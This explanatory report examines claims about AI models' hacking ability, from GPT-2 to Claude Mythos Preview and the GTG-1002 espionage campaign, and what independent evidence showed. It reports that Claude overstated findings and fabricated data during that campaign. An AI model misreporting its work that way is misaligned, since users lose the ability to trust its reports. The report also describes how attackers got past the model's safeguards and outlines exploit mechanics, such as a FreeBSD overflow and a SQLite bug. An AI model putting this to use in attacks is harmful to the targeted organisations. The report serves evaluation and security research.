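# Claims about AI hacking ability and what independent evidence later showed

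## How claims about a model's hacking ability are made and checked

On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic announced in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the company's new model had found thousands of serious security flaws in other people's software. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 suspected flaws on a public dashboard. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, and the software's maintainers had released fixes for 629.

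Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read and write code. A model that can fix a flaw in code can often work out how to exploit it. Developers therefore test their models for hacking ability and publish the results, usually when they announce the model. Outsiders then spend weeks or months checking how much of the announcement was right.

### A flaw, an exploit and a zero-day

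A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do something it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues describe a fairly simple, 17-year-old vulnerability in the part of the FreeBSD operating system that shares files over a network. When another computer asks to log in, FreeBSD copies data from the request into a 128-byte space in memory, starting 32 bytes in, which leaves room for 96 bytes. It should reject anything longer, but its length check allows up to 400 bytes. A stranger on the internet can therefore overwrite up to 304 bytes of memory beyond the end of the space.

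An exploit is working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In this case, the vulnerability is an overflow that lets an attacker make the machine run pieces of its own code in a new order. Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, arranged those pieces so that the server added the attacker's key to its list of keys with full control. The sequence was more than 1,000 bytes long and only 200 would fit in one request, so the model split it across six. The model also worked out an identifier that the server requires from every caller, using details available to anyone from the server. The researchers might have thought the flaw harmless from reading the code, because compilers usually add a guard against this kind of overflow. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the guard was missing.

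The flaw was a zero-day until FreeBSD's maintainers heard of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. People also use the term more loosely. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *zero day attack* as an attack on a "previously unknown" vulnerability, without specifying who did not know about it. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists several competing meanings of zero-day, including a flaw that becomes public before a fix is available, even if the maker already knew about it.

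Publicly disclosed flaws usually get an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities; the FreeBSD flaw is CVE-2026-4747. Once a fix is out, security researchers call the flaw an N-day. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days, because many machines go unpatched for a while and attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw.

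Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and an attacker could trigger many of them from another machine. Yet after several thousand scans the model had not turned any of those into a working remote attack, because Linux stacks several defences on top of one another. (It did write exploits for attackers who already have an ordinary account on the machine.)

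Finding flaws is also harder to measure than exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most of them measure exploiting. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had much room to improve. Claims about finding flaws therefore rely on bug counts, which depend on how hard people looked as well as on how good the model is.

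### How testers get a score

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the solver breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. CTFs are easy to mark, but each one tests a narrow skill. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack of many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release, built a range called The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes its 32 steps, which run from a first look around a company's network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Some researchers convert scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

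To carry out hacking tasks, a model needs more than a chat window. It needs a scaffold: the tools, prompts and surrounding software that let it act. In Anthropic's simple scaffold, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then assigned separate copies of the model to different files, starting with the highest rated. A final copy filtered out reports that were correct but trivial.

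Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, and weak elicitation gives scores that are too low. Much of it depends on how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) testers let the model use. AISI allowed 100 million per attempt on its ranges. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so the institute expected it to score higher with more tokens.

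The number of attempts matters as much, and it may not be clear from a headline figure. According to Epoch AI, AISI's CTF scores are average success rates for a single attempt, whereas OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each of its own cyber ranges and counts the range as solved if any of them works. A model that succeeds one time in five has about a 97% chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁶), so it could score 20% or 97% depending on the method. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the lower when the first failure would expose them.

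Two correct scores for the same model name can also differ because they come from different checkpoints, which are versions saved during the model's development. Later checkpoints can be stronger. In its first tests, AISI saw Mythos Preview finish one range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts and fail to complete a second, Cooling Tower. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that about a month later, a newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

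A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them, even though their abilities may still differ a great deal. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives the example of CyberGym, an academic benchmark on which models went from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. The achievable maximum can be lower than 100%. Epoch AI judged about 5% of CyberGym's tasks too vaguely described to solve as intended, and suspected that the benchmark was essentially saturated. Anthropic calls CyberGym a vulnerability-finding benchmark, but the model starts with a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it.

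### Evidence, from the developer outwards

Independent evidence means results from people who neither built the model nor depend on its developer, and who state any conditions on their access to it. Few sources fully meet this standard. Sources further from the developer come closer to meeting it, but they tend to be published later, and they reveal less about the model itself.

A system card is the developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. It is often the most detailed source available when a model is announced, and the developer decides what goes in. Some cards include outside work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on evaluations by AISI and the safety lab Apollo Research. Readers can normally check a card's claims by testing the product. They could not do this with Mythos Preview because Anthropic published a 244-page card without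 putting the model on sale, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted.

Benchmarks that a developer runs itself are good for comparing its own models, since it can hold the set-up constant. Anthropic, for instance, runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash each one causes on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Outsiders cannot repeat that test without access to the model. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that tests built on published flaws have a further weakness, because the model may remember the answer. Partly for that reason, they turned to zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. Anthropic also said later that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough when it released Mythos Preview. When academics built two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Anthropic worked with them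 to run the model but still controlled access to it.

Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of the bugs they found, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. They admitted that this made some claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of their bug reports. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the fingerprint. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the same report existed in April. Someone still has to run the code to check whether the flaw is real and how bad it is.

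Government institutes and outside firms can test a model directly if the developer gives them access. These tests are usually the best early evidence of ability, provided the test conditions are reported too. For the tests in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute had access to OpenAI's model before its public release and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Such results indicate what a model can do, but much less about what a member of the public could do with it. The targets are also easier to attack than real ones. AISI's first test ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder range, with stronger security controls and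 no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that even this range had no security team watching, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Private firms' tests can be harder to check than those of institutes. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview on its own benchmark, and Epoch AI could not confirm any further details with the firm.

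Software maintainers are well placed to judge a model's reports because they know what their code is meant to do, which a model or a hired reviewer may get wrong. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices, describes a Mythos Preview scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, his team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The result is strong evidence about curl but weaker evidence about the model, because other AI tools had already led to 200 or 300 bug fixes in curl and few easy finds remained. Stenberg never used the model himself, and wrote that it might do much better on other code.

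Public vulnerability records cover far more software than one maintainer can. VulnCheck, a security firm that sells vulnerability data, tracks the output of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they can secure their software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of those published in 2026 up to early November. Such totals depend heavily on what people count. VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 629. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) traced both figures to Anthropic's own records, in which 217 entries have the status "fixed" and maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own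 products. The 6,009 "confirmed" flaws are not all new or important, since they include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers will probably never fix. A rise in the count may also reflect greater spending. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and Epoch AI thought earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget.

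Observed attacks are the evidence that depends least on the developer, and the only direct evidence of harm. VulnCheck knew of attacks using 2 of its 442 CVEs, so attackers had made little visible use of the flaws Anthropic disclosed. The figure does not measure how often attackers used AI to find flaws themselves. It could be low because the disclosed flaws were of little use to attackers, because the fixes came in time, or because nobody noticed the attacks.

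### Three claims in one announcement

Announcements of this kind usually make claims about what the model can do, how far it exceeds earlier models and what will happen in the world as a result. The April post on Mythos Preview made all three. It said that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, that it had produced 181 working exploits in a Firefox test where its predecessor managed two, and that its arrival was a "watershed moment for security".

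Claims about an ability, a jump in ability, and real-world consequences need different evidence. One exploit that an independent tester can reproduce is enough to show an ability, at least for that target, while a failed test may only mean that the testers did too little to bring the ability out. Showing a jump requires running older models on the same tasks, with the same budget and number of tries, on a benchmark that is not saturated. Consequences depend on things outside the model, such as who can use it, how quickly people install fixes, and how they respond to the warning itself. If a developer holds a model back and maintainers use the time to repair their software, the attacks may never come, and outsiders will have difficulty telling whether the warning worked or was a false alarm.

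Each of the eight cases, from 2019 to December 2026, gets a separate verdict on ability, jump and consequences. A developer has overstated a claim if later independent evidence falls short of the claim's plain meaning, and understated it if the evidence exceeds that meaning. A low test score also counts as a claim. If other testers get much better results from the same checkpoint with a better scaffold, the first score understated the model's ability. Better results from a later checkpoint do not count against the original score, though they may well count against a forecast. A claim stays open if outsiders have not been able to check it, as with most of the "thousands" of flaws claimed in April.

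## Before 2025: an alarming exploit result and test scores that were too low

Developers were withholding models on safety grounds before any of those models could hack. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English. OpenAI published a much smaller version but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with fake posts, and automate spam and phishing, but it did not list hacking among these concerns. It called withholding the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

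OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though one of its research partners had tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. Few people had access to the full model before then, so the lack of strong evidence of misuse over those nine months is weak evidence either way.

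The digital-rights group EFF complained at the time that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up. Doubters still cite the episode. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus noted that some of the people who wrote the GPT-2 post, including Dario Amodei, later moved to Anthropic, and he described the pattern as "scare, hype, release". The episode is a poor precedent for hacking claims, because nobody had claimed that GPT-2 could hack. OpenAI's claims about the model's writing held up reasonably well. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples.

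### Thirteen flaws out of fifteen

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues made a much more specific claim in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. One-day vulnerabilities, like N-days, are public but not yet patched everywhere. The University of Illinois researchers collected 15 of them in open-source software, including WordPress plug-ins, a Python package and a tool for running programs in isolation. They rebuilt each vulnerable system in a sandbox, then gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the public description of the flaw, a terminal, a web browser, a code interpreter and web search. The scaffold took 91 lines of code.

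GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%). GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none. Fang and colleagues suggested GPT-4's success might be an "emergent capability", meaning one that appears suddenly as models improve, and questioned the wide deployment of such agents.

GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws in at least one of five attempts. On average, 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. At $3.52 per attempt, each successful exploit cost an average of $8.80, compared with the researchers' rough estimate of $25 for a human expert.

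Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%, or one flaw. It identified the right vulnerability in a third of the cases but could exploit only one of those. The agent tended to settle on one type of attack and try variations of it without switching to another. Fang and colleagues suspected that a better scaffold would help, and a follow-up by an overlapping group supported them. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) tested teams of cooperating agents on 14 real flaws without describing the flaws to them. The teams did up to 4.3 times better than earlier set-ups, so the 7% partly reflected the scaffold's limits.

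The main dispute was over the 87%. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those, so it can't simply have recited exploits from memory, but it could have looked them up. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, linked from their entries in the US government's vulnerability database. Most were a few lines long. One, for a flaw in a ticket-booking system, seemed to consist of requesting a web address and reading a secret key in the reply. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was probably finding and running other people's exploits, which is useful automation but not the ability to write exploits.

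The fall to 7% doesn't show whether the agent was writing exploits or finding them online, because removing the description takes away both the information needed to write an exploit and the search terms needed to find one. Logs of the runs would show which it had been doing, but Fang and colleagues published neither logs nor code, and withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only a description, it failed because the description left out a necessary detail. But Rohlf reported this for only one flaw, and mentioned neither tools nor repeated attempts. It therefore remains unclear whether GPT-4 could write these exploits itself. The narrower finding, that a cheap agent with a description and web access could carry out the attack, is still a concern for anyone running unpatched software.

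Rohlf also made a broad claim. It was "simply not true", Rohlf wrote, that current models were dangerous for cybersecurity, and they helped defenders by orders of magnitude more than attackers. Rohlf gave no measurements for either statement. (Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a later paper in a series of security tests, thanks Rohlf for feedback and guidance.)

Later results suggest that the 15 flaws were easy ones. *CVE-Bench* (2025) uses 40 real web flaws, all with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. According to a table of published results in *CyberEvolver* (2026), the first agents to try it exploited at most 12.5% of them, even when given the descriptions. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Both figures come from the original version of the benchmark, which auditors had by then found problems with, so the comparison is approximate.

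The look-up objection is also much weaker for newer models. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gave agents a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. No public exploit existed for it, so the agents had to work from the source code, a debugger and trial and error. They solved most of the challenges in under an hour.

By 2026, doubters were using the 87% figure to support their case. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport cited it to argue that the ability Anthropic was announcing was years old, and wrongly credited it to IBM. Newport also relied on tests in which the security firm AISLE had given small models the vulnerable code directly.

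### How tools and retries change a score

A week after the Illinois paper, Meta published a much less alarming result in *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). The researchers generated small programs with planted flaws and asked models for an input that would exploit each one. Because the programs were new, the models could not have memorised the answers. Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, in which the input has to overrun a space in memory and change a value stored nearby. The researchers concluded that models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", but added that models' ability to exploit flaws might grow as they got better at coding.

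Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard. Meta put the whole program in the prompt and required the model to answer without reasoning or running anything. Project Zero's system, Naptime, gave a model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt.

Glazunov and Brand published GPT-4's work on one of Meta's programs both ways. The program reads a number, a length and a piece of text of that length, then copies the text into a 32-byte space without checking that it fits. The model passes if it makes the program crash. Under Meta's prompt, GPT-4 answered with four Bs followed by a row of As. That is long enough to overflow the space, but the program never copies it. The program reads the Bs as the number and the first four As as a length of about 1.1 billion. It then finds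 far less text than that and stops with an error instead of crashing.

With Naptime's tools, GPT-4 read the program one function at a time and identified the unchecked copy. Its first input left out the opening number, so the program again read four As as the length. This time GPT-4 received the error message, identified the mistake and tried again with a valid number, the length 40 and forty As. The program copied all forty into the 32-byte space, and a memory checker detected the overflow and stopped the program. GPT-4 had also got the input format wrong without the tools, but in that attempt it had no way to find and correct the mistake.

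Repeated attempts also help. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several theories within one attempt, but found this inefficient, so they restarted it many times instead. The system could check automatically which attempt had caused a crash, and an attacker with a copy of the software could do the same.

Their scores on Meta's buffer overflow tests, on a scale from 0 to 1, separate the effect of tools from that of retries:

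| Model | One try, no tools | 20 tries, no tools | One try with tools | 20 tries with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, tools mattered far more than retries. In twenty tries without tools, it never fully solved a task and earned only half marks on some. Google's headline twentyfold improvement compares the score of 1.00 with the 0.05 in Meta's paper. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly gained from the tools, so the tools seem to have brought out an ability that only the stronger models had. Glazunov and Brand also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72 by adding one sentence to the prompt telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability.

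Naptime's other headline result was a rise in the top score on Meta's "advanced memory corruption" tests from 0.24 to 0.76, but a fair part of that gain came from a fault in the tests. Some of the programs had a much easier solution than Meta intended, because an unexpected character was enough to crash them. With that shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, which was still higher than the 0.32 it scored in 20 tries without Naptime.

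Bhatt and colleagues had written that reliably solving tests like these would indicate a significant breakthrough in models' ability to exploit vulnerabilities. About two months later, GPT-4 Turbo was reliably solving one category of the tests, but Glazunov and Brand did not see a breakthrough. They called the models' vulnerability research "admittedly rather basic" and thought the tools needed substantial progress before they could make a difference to security researchers' daily work. Each test program is small and certain to contain a bug, whereas much of the real work is deciding where to look. Meta's scores had understated what the models could do, but Project Zero did not dispute its forecast that those models would cause little disruption.

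### From 30% to 95% on school-level puzzles

Early scores on a second benchmark were also too low. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in the original tests. Google DeepMind later reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81, and another group reached 72 of 100 with a specially designed scaffold. In December 2024, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, by Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, reported 95% with fairly ordinary methods. The group excluded 15 tasks, mostly because they needed web pages that were no longer available, so the 95% is 81 of 85.

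These figures come from different models and slightly different sets of tasks, so the rise from 29% to 95% isn't all due to better elicitation. Palisade's own runs are a fairer comparison. With the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks (30%) with one try and 43 (50%) with ten tries. That scaffold allowed ten actions per task, showed the model only its last five, and cut each result to 500 characters. Agents often found the flag but ran out of actions before they could submit it.

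Turtayev and colleagues showed GPT-4o its full history, installed the tools it kept trying to use, and raised the limit to 30 turns. They also had it write down its reasoning before each action. The agent solved 81 tasks when it had five tries at each and another OpenAI model, o1-preview, drew up a plan partway through. When GPT-4o did the planning as well, it solved 79, up from 26, without any retraining. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, solved 71 when it replaced GPT-4o for everything except the planning, so anyone relying on the original scaffold would have badly underrated both models.

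Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The researchers became suspicious when an agent submitted flags belonging to other tasks, so they asked it to guess flags without solving anything. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns, which suggested those tasks were easy. Counting all nine as failures would still leave at least 72 of the 85 tasks solved. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model had seen other answers, but they believed most of the improvement was genuine.

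InterCode-CTF no longer tests the best models. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) uses it for small models that can run on people's own machines. Weak elicitation is still a problem, though, now often because the token budget is too small. AISI and the security firm Irregular reported this in March 2026 in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Later AISI tests in software engineering, mathematics and other fields suggested the same.

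### A real flaw in SQLite

None of these tests showed that a model could find an unknown flaw in software that people use. In November 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that an AI agent had found such a vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and was part of Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind that had grown out of Naptime.

The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked whether similar problems remained elsewhere. Attackers often work this way, and a concrete starting point suits a language model better than an open-ended search. In the successful run, the agent's first test failed because it relied on an extension that wasn't installed. The agent then searched the code for a substitute, chose a built-in feature called generate_series, and crashed the program with a one-line query.

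The bug the agent hit was slightly different from the one it had been looking for. SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero and uses −1 as a special value for the row's ID. One function did not allow for this value, so it calculated a position of −2 in a list and, in the released form of the program, would have written data just before the start of the list in memory. The team judged the bug likely to be exploitable, but the agent had produced only a crash, not a working attack.

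Google Project Zero reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached any official release. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The fix is good outside evidence that the flaw was real, but it is little evidence of how often Big Sleep succeeded, because Google described one successful run and did not say how many others had failed.

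The comparison with older methods was also uncertain. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs, had not found the flaw, and a further 150 hours of processor time did not uncover it. But the usual fuzzing set-ups for SQLite had either left out generate_series or tested an older version of the faulty function. The team called its results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer built for this target would probably be at least as effective. According to profserious in *The 'Mythos Moment'*, Big Sleep had found another SQLite vulnerability by July 2025.

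## Anthropic's November 2025 report of a spying campaign run largely by AI

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that spies had used its model Claude against real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company noticed in mid-September and investigated for ten days. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it.

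The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions but did not give a number or name the victims.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In its shorter public post, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours trying to get into a system, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

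Claude was also unreliable. Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In the public post, Anthropic mentioned only occasional fabrications.

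The post also misstated the peak rate as "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Anthropic had argued that the pace proved Claude was working on its own and not just advising someone. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing, so a program must have been sending the requests. But the rate doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made, or how good they were.

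### What the 80–90% covers

The figure leaves out the work of building the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had done this work and that it was the hardest part of the whole system (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). He estimated that without AI the campaign would have taken a team of about ten, but said it still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic".

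Anthropic also described the 80–90% in different ways. It was a share of tactical work in the full report and a share of "the campaign" in the public post. In December, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress it was a share of the work "that previously required humans to do". These shares could differ considerably. A count of individual actions would give thousands of routine scans far more weight than one decision about whom to attack. Anthropic said it based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, but did not explain the calculation.

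Others changed the claim further when they summarised it. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that, according to Anthropic, the group had breached at least 30 organisations. Anthropic had actually reported 30 targets and a handful of breaches. The House Committee on Homeland Security was more cautious than Anthropic, calling the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its press release *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

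### The case against the report

Critics mainly objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses, domain names and fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". In BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suggested that Anthropic had omitted the indicators to avoid being called out. The outlet asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

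Publishing indicators is normal practice. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* cites a recent advisory on Chinese state hacking, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners gave detailed indicators. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* describes a case involving AI. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity reported that a group with suspected links to China was using language models, and it published indicators. Volexity admitted that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI. It based its conclusion partly on the group's "nonsensical decisions" and the pace and variety of the group's campaigns.

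Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to release them to the public. Graham repeated under oath that Anthropic had shared them with partners, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He also told the committee that most of the infiltration attempts had failed. If Anthropic did share the indicators, some outsiders have been able to check parts of its account since 2025, but everyone else has to rely on the company's word that it shared them.

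The Record noted that the report also gave no reasons for blaming China. Klein later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that it chose targets China's Ministry of State Security would want. He also said that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was more evidence he couldn't disclose. Working hours are weak evidence, since other countries share China's time zone and hackers can fake a schedule. The overlaps would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't assess them without the details. A Chinese embassy spokesperson, quoted in Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

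Some experts thought it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group could have built its own tool, and that Anthropic was likely to notice misuse of Claude. She inferred that the hackers wanted to be seen, perhaps as a message to Washington. Another possibility is that Claude was the best tool available and the group expected to avoid detection for a while. There is little public evidence for either explanation.

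Another objection was that the attackers had used common tools. Beaumont expected existing defences to detect those tools, so he thought the report probably had no practical importance for defenders. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

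Anthropic had reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on free, open-source security tools. It argued that this made the case more worrying, because the gain came from running ordinary tools quickly and in combination, which other groups could copy. Beaumont and Anthropic could both be right, because defenders may not need new ways to detect the tools but still have a bigger problem if one operator can do the work of ten.

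Critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. A security consultant quoted by The Stack described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta had released open models. Anthropic ended the report by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence. In his testimony about the case, Graham also called for tight limits on China's access to advanced chips, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

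Anthropic had made a faulty claim about AI hacking before. In 2024, its security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that the company's Opus model could identify complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". Heelan, who later ran the QuickJS experiments, pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the bug and its fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

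Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the intrusions never happened. Publishing the report could also hurt Anthropic, because it admitted that spies had got past the company's safeguards and used its product to break into other organisations, and that the product had given them false information about what it found.

### What came out in the following year

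SC Media expected more clarity in "the coming days and weeks", and said people usually look for indicators, third-party validation and government statements after such a claim. By autumn 2026, no victim, government or incident-response company appears to have published its own evidence of the GTG-1002 intrusions, and nobody appears to have published evidence against them.

Some apparent confirmation of the campaign only repeats Anthropic's account. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, has an entry attributing the campaign to a "likely China nexus" group. Nearly every line of the entry cites the same reference and closely follows Anthropic's description. The entry makes the case easier to compare with others, but adds no new evidence that the campaign happened.

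In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, publicly told the Senate Intelligence Committee about criminals or spies who had used an AI tool for extortion against governments, health care, emergency services and religious institutions. As Defense One (2026) reported, she was describing a data-extortion operation from August 2025, which is separate from the September spying campaign.

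In June 2026, Anthropic released *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on their own risk scale. The group had used 30 known attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, and the researchers thought its scaffold set it apart. Only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) had used Claude to move from one machine to others inside a victim's network, while 69% had used it to prepare malware and other tools. GTG-1002 was therefore unusual even among the attackers Anthropic caught, and people who took it as typical of hacking in 2025 were mistaken. The sample isn't representative, though, because Anthropic picked accounts whose activity it could describe in detail.

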